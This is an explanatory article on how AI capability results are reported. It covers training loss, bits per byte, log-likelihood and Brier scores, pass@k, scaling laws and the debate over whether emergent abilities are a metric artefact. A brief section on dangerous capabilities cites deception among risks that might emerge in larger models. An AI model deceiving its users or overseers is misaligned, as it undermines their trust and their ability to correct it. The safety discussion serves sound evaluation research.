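# Reporting AI capability results: training loss, binary benchmarks and continuous metrics

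## What a capability result measures

A capability result is a number that describes how well an AI model performs some kind of task. When a developer releases a language model, it usually publishes a table of these numbers, such as the share of exam questions the model answered correctly or the share of programming problems for which its code passed the tests. Most of these percentages are averages of a *binary metric*, a score that marks each task right or wrong. The same model on the same tasks also yields finer numbers, such as the probability it gave to each correct answer, and its training produces a long record of how well it predicted text. Researchers disagree about how much of this a developer should publish alongside the percentages, and about which number should get the most weight. All of these numbers come from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next piece of text.

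### From next-token probabilities to loss

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called the *tokenizer* splits it into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each position, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

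*Loss* measures how improbable the model found the text. Take the probability that the model gave to each actual token, take its natural logarithm, change the sign, and average over the N tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. Probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so a lower loss is better. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when it has base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Some papers instead report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

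Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, which is awkward when two models use different tokenizers. *Bits per byte* (BPB) uses the length of the text instead, where a byte is one plain English letter or space:

BPB = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Bits per byte (BPB) is the number of bits a compression program would need for each byte of the text if it relied on the model's predictions. Figures in *Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper about a contest for compact models, show how much the conversion from per-token loss matters. A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes per token, and one with 8,192 tokens covers about 3.7. The contest's baseline model reached 1.2244 BPB with the smaller vocabulary, or a loss of about 2.04 nats per token. A model with the larger vocabulary and the same BPB would have a loss of about 3.14 nats per token, so it would look far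 worse on a per-token chart even though it compressed the text equally well. BPB does not completely remove the tokenizer's influence, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

*Training loss* is the loss on the text that the model is learning from. *Held-out loss*, or validation loss, is the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. If each training text is used only once, the two are nearly equal, because the program computes the loss on each new batch before it updates the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that, in such a case, the smoothed training loss matched the validation loss roughly to within sampling error, which was 0.001 to 0.002.

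Training loss stops tracking held-out loss once a developer repeats data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models that made more passes over a smaller stock of text had lower training loss but higher held-out loss, because they had overfitted to the repeated text. A published training loss therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of passes.

### From general text to a single answer

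Held-out loss is usually measured on many kinds of text. According to *Byte Language Models* (2026), the validation set for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Very common strings can dominate an average over such a collection and hide differences on rarer strings, according to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text.

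A benchmark score needs something narrower, namely the probability of one particular answer after one particular question. The logarithm of that probability is the *log-likelihood*:

ln P(answer | question) = Σ ln p(answer tokenᵢ | question, earlier answer tokens)

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their widely used evaluation library computes the log-probability of an answer given a question. The program joins the question and the answer, runs the whole string through the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The calculation is the same as for loss, but without the averaging. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, stress that the result describes a single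 benchmark question rather than a corpus, so each question has its own relation to training compute.

### Two questions and their scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo take an example from ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. Which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system? The options are A, safety goggles; B, breathing mask; C, rubber gloves; and D, lead apron. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" a model gives probability 0.36 to A, 0.30 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.04 to D, with the remaining 0.20 going to all the other tokens in its vocabulary. (These probabilities are invented, like all the others in this example.)

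Suppose we ask a model the open question "What is the capital of Australia?" The tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". The model gives "Can" a probability of 0.6 and, after "Can", gives "berra" a probability of 0.6. It gives "Sydney" 0.3. If the model always stops after the name, the probability of the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| | Mold spores (four options) | Capital of Australia (open) |
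|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.30 (0.375 among the options) | 0.36 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.20 nats | −1.02 nats |
| Brier score | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.16 |

*Accuracy* on the mold question is 0 because the model gives the highest of the four probabilities to A, which is wrong. *Exact match* compares the answer a model writes with the reference answer. A model that always writes its most probable token would fail the mold question by writing "A" and pass the open question by writing "Canberra". On the open question, accuracy and exact match are the same.

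For the *Brier score*, the program first rescales the option probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.45, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.05. It then takes the difference between each probability and the correct value, which is 1 for B and 0 for the rest, and adds the squared differences to get 0.45² + (1 − 0.375)² + 0.125² + 0.05² = 0.61. A perfect answer scores 0, and equal probabilities on all four options score 0.75. An open question has no list of options, so someone has to define one. With two outcomes, "Canberra" and anything else, the score is 0.64² + 0.64² = 0.82.

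*Olmo 3* (2025) and *Signal and Noise* (2025) both define bits per byte (BPB) for an answer as its negative log-likelihood in bits divided by its length in bytes. The letter B with the space before it takes 2 bytes, so its BPB is 1.74 ÷ 2 = 0.87. "Canberra" with the space before it takes 9 bytes, so its BPB is 1.47 ÷ 9 = 0.16. The model assigned similar probabilities to both answers, so the gap comes almost entirely from their lengths. BPB is useful for comparing models on one question or one benchmark, but much less useful for comparing questions.

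Suppose that after a little more training the model gives 0.35 to A, 0.34 to B, 0.08 to C and 0.03 to D. Accuracy on the mold question is still 0, but the log-likelihood of B has risen from −1.20 to −1.08 and the Brier score has fallen from 0.61 to 0.53. Both are *continuous metrics*, scores that can show small improvements on a single task. A continuous metric can also improve without the model getting closer to choosing the right answer. If B rose to 0.40 and A to 0.45, both at the expense of tokens outside the list, BPB would improve because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. The model would still pick the goggles, so accuracy, which depends on how the correct answer compares with the others, would stay at 0.

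An evaluator can also score the text of the answers instead of their letters. The prompt contains only the question, and the program computes the log-likelihood of each option written out. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the sum. Suppose "breathing mask" (15 bytes with its leading space) gets −6.0 and "lead apron" (11 bytes) gets −5.5. The program picks "lead apron" if it compares these sums, but "breathing mask" if it first divides each sum by the option's length in bytes, which gives −0.40 for the mask and −0.50 for the apron. The library of Biderman and colleagues offers both methods.

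The scoring format can change a model's accuracy a lot, so accuracy figures are hard to compare when the format isn't reported. On the harder ARC questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 56.7% for the open model Mixtral-8x7B with written-out answers and 81.3% with lettered options. Falcon-7B did worse with lettered options, scoring 25.9%, about the level of guessing, compared with 40.2% on written-out answers.

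### Answers that the model writes

In *log-likelihood scoring*, the evaluator supplies possible answers and the program looks up the probability the model assigns to each. The model generates no text, and the process involves no randomness. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, describes this as the standard way to test a *base model*, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason. Base models often cannot answer in a clean format. For models with that further training, the usual method since about 2024 has been to let the model generate a reply, then extract the final answer and compare it with the reference answer.

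Generated answers are closer to what users get, but they are harder to mark. For example, "It's Canberra" fails a strict exact match with "Canberra". Biderman and colleagues consider this the key problem in the field, because one idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings agree are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions and unit tests for code avoid this problem. Log-likelihood scoring, however, requires the model's probabilities, which many companies that sell access to models do not release.

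A model usually draws each token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often, so repeated attempts differ. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. For Canberra, it would be 0.36 if the model drew tokens exactly according to its probabilities, but 1 if it always wrote the most probable token.

Results for code and mathematics often come as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a known pass rate p this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for Canberra and k = 5 gives 0.89. In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate from a few samples into the formula gives too low a figure on average, as Chen and colleagues explained in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. Their remedy is to draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the c that pass, and work out the chance that k samples picked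 from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With 3 successes in 10 samples, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92, while the naive formula gives 0.83. A benchmark result is the average pass@k over all problems. It depends on the sampling settings. Lambert notes that a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied, can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

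### Checkpoints and training curves

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. A training curve plots loss against the number of tokens processed, and it typically falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. *Olmo 3* shows these curves for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, over 5.93 trillion and 5.5 trillion tokens respectively, alongside the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

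An evaluator can also run a benchmark on every checkpoint, as *How2Everything* (2026) does with a benchmark of how-to instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, scored 0.09 at training step 9,000, 2.61 at step 46,000, 7.10 at step 187,000 and 10.43 at step 928,646, the last pretraining checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter version took 1.9 million steps to reach 1.59, then rose to 6.39 after midtraining, a shorter, later stage of training on selected data. A reader who saw only the final score could not tell that three quarters of it was gained during midtraining.

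A model can learn unevenly even when its loss curve is smooth. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts and found that it tends to drop from high to low within a limited stretch of training, at widely different times for different tokens. The overall curve is smooth because it averages a very large number of these drops.

### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

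Curves can also run across models. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that predicts loss or another score from model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to data. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that the original work was based on more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. The formula describes such data well, but according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions get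 worse as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the new model.

Benchmark scores are less predictable than training loss. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an *emergent ability* as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Wei, Tay and colleagues also measured loss on six such tasks and found that it improved in small models whose benchmark scores had not moved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, leaves open whether an ability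 still counts as emergent if a finer metric rises smoothly.

### Two proposals for fuller reporting

Two changes to reporting practice would make more of these numbers public, and a developer could adopt either without the other. Developers could publish loss and benchmark scores for checkpoints throughout training, not only the finished model's scores. They could also publish a continuous metric beside each binary one on the same tasks, so that an accuracy of 0 on the mold question would appear with the correct answer's 0.87 bits per byte. Only the developer can provide a training record, unless it releases its checkpoints, as the Allen Institute does. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute a continuous metric.

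## The case for publishing a continuous metric beside accuracy

The argument for reporting a continuous metric beside accuracy goes back to BIG-bench, a 2022 crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then jumped. Srivastava and colleagues, who compiled BIG-bench, observed that the models' log-probabilities on these tasks improved smoothly, and discussed whether the choice of metric was partly responsible for the jumps.

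Wei and colleagues tested Google's LaMDA models on six BIG-bench tasks and found that loss improved before the benchmark scores did. On the three tasks with written answers, such as unscrambling the letters of a word, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the error rate started to drop.

The three multiple-choice tasks are more awkward. Loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave fewer probabilities very close to 0. The right and wrong options drew apart only at the scale where accuracy rose. So some of the smooth improvement on those tasks was not progress towards choosing the right option. (One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy too.)

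Wei and colleagues concluded that accuracy can hide real improvement, but that the loss curves did not explain the jumps or show where they would occur. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that models improve smoothly, and that many reported jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric and secondarily from test sets too small to measure weak models. They expressed this argument as a simple mathematical model and tested its predictions.

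### From smooth loss to a sudden jump

The model starts from a scaling law with one variable, the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so loss falls as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and their argument does not depend on it. Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it lets loss approach zero, which is reasonable for arithmetic because the right answer is fully predictable.

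Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance of getting one token right:

p = exp(−loss)

Now take an answer of L tokens and a metric that gives credit only if all of them are right. If every token has the same chance p, regardless of what happened at the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

| Success per token | Loss (nats) | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
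|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Suppose that α is −0.5. A model then needs about 10 times as many parameters to raise its probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8, and about another 19-fold increase to reach 0.95. In the first step, accuracy on ten-token answers grows by a factor of 110, but on an ordinary chart it rises only from about 0 to 0.11. In the second step, it rises to 0.60. The chart therefore looks flat at first and then rises steeply, and the rise begins later for longer answers.

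The last column of the table is the expected *token edit distance*, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It is roughly L × (1 − p) and falls from 5 to 2 to 0.5, with no flat stretch at the start, even though the model and its answers are the same.

Multiple-choice questions have a threshold even though their answers are short, because a model earns no credit until it rates the correct option above the others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, while the benchmark result becomes 1 as soon as that score crosses a fixed threshold. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a thresholded metric can jump even if the underlying quantity changes only in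 tiny steps. It also derives the same power formula for answers with several fields. If a model fills in each of k fields correctly with probability s, and an answer counts only when all of them are correct, the average score is s^k.

### What a small test set can miss

An accuracy of 0.001 is hard to tell from 0 on a chart, and a test of 100 questions usually can't separate the two, because a model with that accuracy has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong. An evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

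Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's *resolution*, the smallest difference in score that a test set of a given size can show. For accuracy, it is 1 divided by the number of questions. They compare it to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one flip the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and after two it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Token edit distance can show smaller differences using the same answers, because 100 answers of ten tokens contain 1,000 tokens. If half of those tokens are right, the evaluator will almost certainly see it in the score.

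Testing too few models can also make a gradual rise look sudden. In March 2023, OpenAI gave the public access to four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times as large as the next largest. If accuracy rose gradually between those two sizes, a chart of the four models would show a single jump.

### Where the formula breaks down

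Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the error rate is not constant in practice. They defend the formula only as an approximation that produces curves similar to the published ones.

An answer's log-likelihood already takes the earlier tokens into account, so it gives the exact probability that a model sampling from its own probabilities will write that answer, even if the tokens aren't independent. The error comes from using one average p for tokens and questions that differ. For example, if p is 1 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half, the average is 0.8, and the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.11 on ten-token answers. The actual accuracy is 0.50, because the model gets all the easy questions right and almost none of the hard ones.

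Accuracy can also fall faster or more slowly with length than p^L predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy on whole outputs was nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than a constant error rate would allow, which suggests that earlier steps made later errors more likely. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also treats the constant-rate formula as naive, and instead models a token as going wrong once an internal error exceeds a threshold. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. If so, accuracy would decline more slowly than p^L predicts.

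The estimate for edit distance, L × (1 − p), may also be too low. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that once a model writes a wrong token, it conditions everything that follows on a corrupted text. Mistakes may therefore cluster. A metric that requires many things to go right at once will still tend to stay flat and then rise steeply, whichever of these corrections applies. But p^L, calculated from a measured loss, can't be relied on to give the accuracy on a real benchmark.

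### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from the mathematical model that they could check on the GPT-3 family. Performance should improve smoothly if they rescored the same answers with a more linear metric. Small models should show nonzero accuracy if the test set was large enough. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall roughly geometrically, while edit distance should rise roughly in proportion to length.

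"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models on two tasks where earlier papers had reported emergence, multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased, as it had in the earlier papers. Token edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly with model size and worsened roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

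Since both curves were computed from identical outputs, no difference between the models can explain why one jumped and the other didn't. The test is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth at every size, because a line through four models can miss changes between them, especially in the gap below 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues then generated more test questions and scored them with accuracy. All the models, including the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. The earlier scores of zero were therefore small positive accuracies that the smaller test set couldn't detect. This result matters more to a sceptic than the edit-distance result because it doesn't rely on a different metric.

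In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured success rates more finely without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to each question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

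Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a model with 2.4 billion would perform. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four such predictions. Researchers often cite Emoji Movie, a task in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, as an example of an emergent ability. The prediction for that task was 19% too high. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because correct guesses hide small improvements.

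Hu and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues about resolution but reject the argument from changing the metric. They object that a smooth curve for some other score can't explain the sudden rise in exact match, the score they care about. A few months earlier, Wei had similarly replied that someone who asks for a sum wants only the right answer.

### Looking for jumps across BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other model families with reported emergent abilities, so they analysed published BIG-bench results instead. They reasoned that emergence should appear under every reasonable metric if it is a property of the model and task, but mostly under a few metrics if it results from the choice of metric.

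To search for candidates they used an *emergence score* from the BIG-bench project, which divides the total change in performance between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is positive if the best result came from a larger model than the worst. Suppose four models of increasing size score 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50. The median change from one model to the next is 0.01, so the emergence score is 50. If they instead score 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, the total gain is the same but the emergence score is only about 3.

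At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. Those cases fell under 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade (BIG-bench's name for accuracy on multiple-choice questions), accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

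The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it needs to be compared with how often tasks use each metric. If most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whether or not the metrics cause the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, which makes the lack of jumps under other metrics stronger evidence. Changing the metric while keeping the task and model the same provides better evidence still.

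They did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) still cites the fact that jumps disappear under continuous metrics to answer the view that nobody can forecast such abilities. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in 2024 that switching to the Brier score does not make multiple-choice results predictable.

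Wei and colleagues had already run a similar test on written answers and found the opposite. They rescored three emergent tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text, and BLEURT. The jumps remained under all of them, so they concluded that exact match could not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs, so one zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to its reference can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. A metric that gives fractional scores may therefore still behave much like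 pass or fail. Their analysis doesn't cover BLEURT, though, so that part of the earlier finding stands.

### Making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models, so they used these models to test whether the choice of metric could create a jump in scores.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports an experiment on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The networks varied in size and were trained on a standard set of small photographs. Their average reconstruction error fell smoothly as size increased. The paper also scores the same networks by the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, larger networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

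The other experiments used classification. Transformers trained to recognise handwritten characters improved gradually when the researchers scored one image at a time, but their scores rose sharply when the models had to classify every image in a short sequence correctly. A family of older convolutional networks showed the same pattern on handwritten digits, especially when the researchers tested widely spaced model sizes.

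So the choice of metric alone can produce a curve that looks like emergence, in several kinds of network and on data unrelated to language. The researchers chose the cutoffs and group sizes to get this effect, so the experiments can't show how many of the jumps in language models arose the same way.

### What the argument recommends, and what it leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues want benchmark designers to choose the task and the metric separately. Four-digit addition, for example, can be scored by counting correct sums or correct digits. They think continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting how larger models will do. A pass-or-fail metric may need a lot more data, depending on how low the scores are likely to be. A hundred questions are plenty for a model that gets 60% right, but a model that gets 0.1% right will probably score zero on them.

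Publishing both kinds of metric is a natural way to follow this advice, since accuracy measures how often users will get a right answer and the continuous metric can reveal changes while accuracy is still near zero. Zhao says that before claiming emergence, researchers should use a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, look for changes inside the model, and report easy and hard questions separately. An average can look flat because a model is getting worse on the easy questions while it improves on the hard ones.

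Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about *multiple comparisons*. Anyone who looks at enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They count at least 220 BIG-bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at roughly a million. (The product is actually 88,000, and smaller still if most tasks use only some of the metrics.) Even so, if noise made one combination in a thousand look emergent, 88,000 combinations would produce 88 false discoveries. I would expect this to explain isolated cases better than the famous ones — 

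the jump on BIG-bench arithmetic, for example, appeared in both GPT-3 and LaMDA, and noise would rarely strike the same task in two separate families.

The last recommendation in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is that developers release models and their outputs. The LaMDA test was possible only because BIG-bench had released LaMDA's outputs. Outside researchers could not run the same test on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which also had reported emergent abilities, because those models were private.

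The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to result from the analysis, and they state that nothing in the paper rules out such abilities in large language models. They also concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and that human judgement may have thresholds. They discuss two rival explanations with some sympathy. Caballero and colleagues proposed that scaling laws can have real breaks, and Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn discrete pieces of skill, so a task becomes possible once a model has all the pieces it needs.

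Some later evidence favours real transitions in at least some cases. In the mathematical model above, taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln accuracy) = ln L + α × ln(N/c)

which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Hu and colleagues looked for this line on eight tasks that ask a model to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them the line bent, and improvement sped up as the models grew. The other three were so hard that the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

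Long answers can't explain that bend. Hu and colleagues prove that if success at each step of a task follows the power law, success at the whole task follows the line or falls behind it, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole task. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task and that a faster-improving one takes over, but they call their own test of this idea superficial, and they had only 20 questions per task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes from a wider set of studies that metric choice explains some reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during training.

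### Warning of dangerous capabilities

Part of the interest in emergence comes from safety. If abilities really appear without warning, a developer could train a larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not do at all. Schaeffer and colleagues give this as one reason the question matters, and Wei and colleagues list deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might emerge.

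Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. Three successive models with success rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 per step would complete about 0, 11 and 60 out of 100 attempts. An evaluator who recorded only completed attempts would report that the first model couldn't do the task. Scoring the steps as well would show that it got half of them right. That model is much more worrying than one that gets one step in twenty right, though both would score zero on completion.

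A score of zero on a small test may not mean that the current model is safe. If the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this matters depends on how easily that person can recognise a success and on the consequences of failed attempts.

The early signal also has limits. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed small models through training and recorded when the log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its total rise. This always happened before the models acquired the task as measured by accuracy, 3 to 15 times earlier in training. But accuracy at that midpoint was typically between 0 and 15%, so the models could not yet do the task. A rising log-probability can therefore give a developer reason to start testing more carefully,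 but it doesn't show when the ability will arrive. Where improvement speeds up with size, as on the five tasks of Hu and colleagues, a forecast fitted to small models would predict that the ability arrives later than it does.

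## The case for putting pass or fail first

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 blog post, Wei used the sum 15 + 23 to answer the claim that emergence is a mirage. Someone who asks a model for this sum wants 38. Wei accepted that 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thought partial credit for 37 would be little help in testing whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

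Two obvious scoring rules rank wrong answers to this sum differently. Counting correct digits puts 88 ahead of 41, because 88 has one wrong digit and 41 has two. Measuring the numerical error reverses that order, because 88 is off by 50 and 41 by only 3. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to token edit distance, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to rescore GPT-3's arithmetic. A model that writes 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer, but its sum is 7,000 too low.

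Wei also worried about incentives. Researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark should measure the behaviour people want. If developers competed on edit distance, a model could rise in the rankings by getting more digits right without getting any more sums right.

### What users want from an answer

The survey quotes figures from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of the sums right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on these models needs those two numbers, even if the accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly between the two sizes.

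Log-likelihood is harder to criticize as arbitrary because it doesn't require anyone to rank the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer, 38, a probability of 0.01 is better at what the user wants than one that gives it 0.001, although nobody would rely on either model.

Some people can use an answer that is nearly right. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Someone estimating a bill could work with 376, but an accountant couldn't. This is consistent with Wei's claim, which is about many tasks, not all. But even the person estimating a bill would want to know the size of the numerical error, which the share of correct digits doesn't show.

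Partial credit is even harder to define for long tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a 1-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete gradually jumps higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many reported sudden gains in ability disappear under another metric, but says that not all of them are a mirage. Reasoning often consists of several tasks in sequence, and a mistake in one can make the later ones go wrong.

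For the hurdle, we know to measure height. But for many real tasks, nobody knows how to split the work into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved the task. A developer could therefore predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. For such tasks, the pass rate might be the only score with a clear meaning.

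### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Wei's other argument is that some curves jump whichever metric a researcher chooses. One example is a BIG-bench task in which the model converts text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. Cross-entropy on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. The task's usual metric, BLEU, gives partial credit, so the jump doesn't depend on a binary metric. Wei also pointed to tasks on which several partial-credit metrics jump at the same model size.

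Some of the kink in the loss curve may come from extra training data. Wei and colleagues report that the six LaMDA models with 453 million to 29 billion parameters each trained on between 132 and 150 billion tokens. The next model, with 69 billion parameters, trained on 292 billion, and the largest, with 137 billion, on 674 billion. The curve bends at about the point where the amount of data starts to grow. The extra data wouldn't explain why another task, modified arithmetic, has a smoother curve for the same models.

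Other evidence doesn't rely on LaMDA. The survey describes how Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. The transition at that level also appeared in validation loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Du and colleagues likewise found a tipping point that remained under continuous metrics.

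Windows on Theory describes experiments on learning parities, where the answer depends on whether a certain set of inputs contains an odd or even number of 1s. Both the error rate and the loss dropped suddenly, even though the network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing gradually. A developer who published loss beside accuracy would have shown two abrupt changes and missed the gradual progress inside the network.

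Some critics attributed the sudden jumps to the way results are plotted, because most scaling plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which can make a gradual curve look steep. Wei replotted one of the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. He also defended the logarithmic axis, arguing that developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

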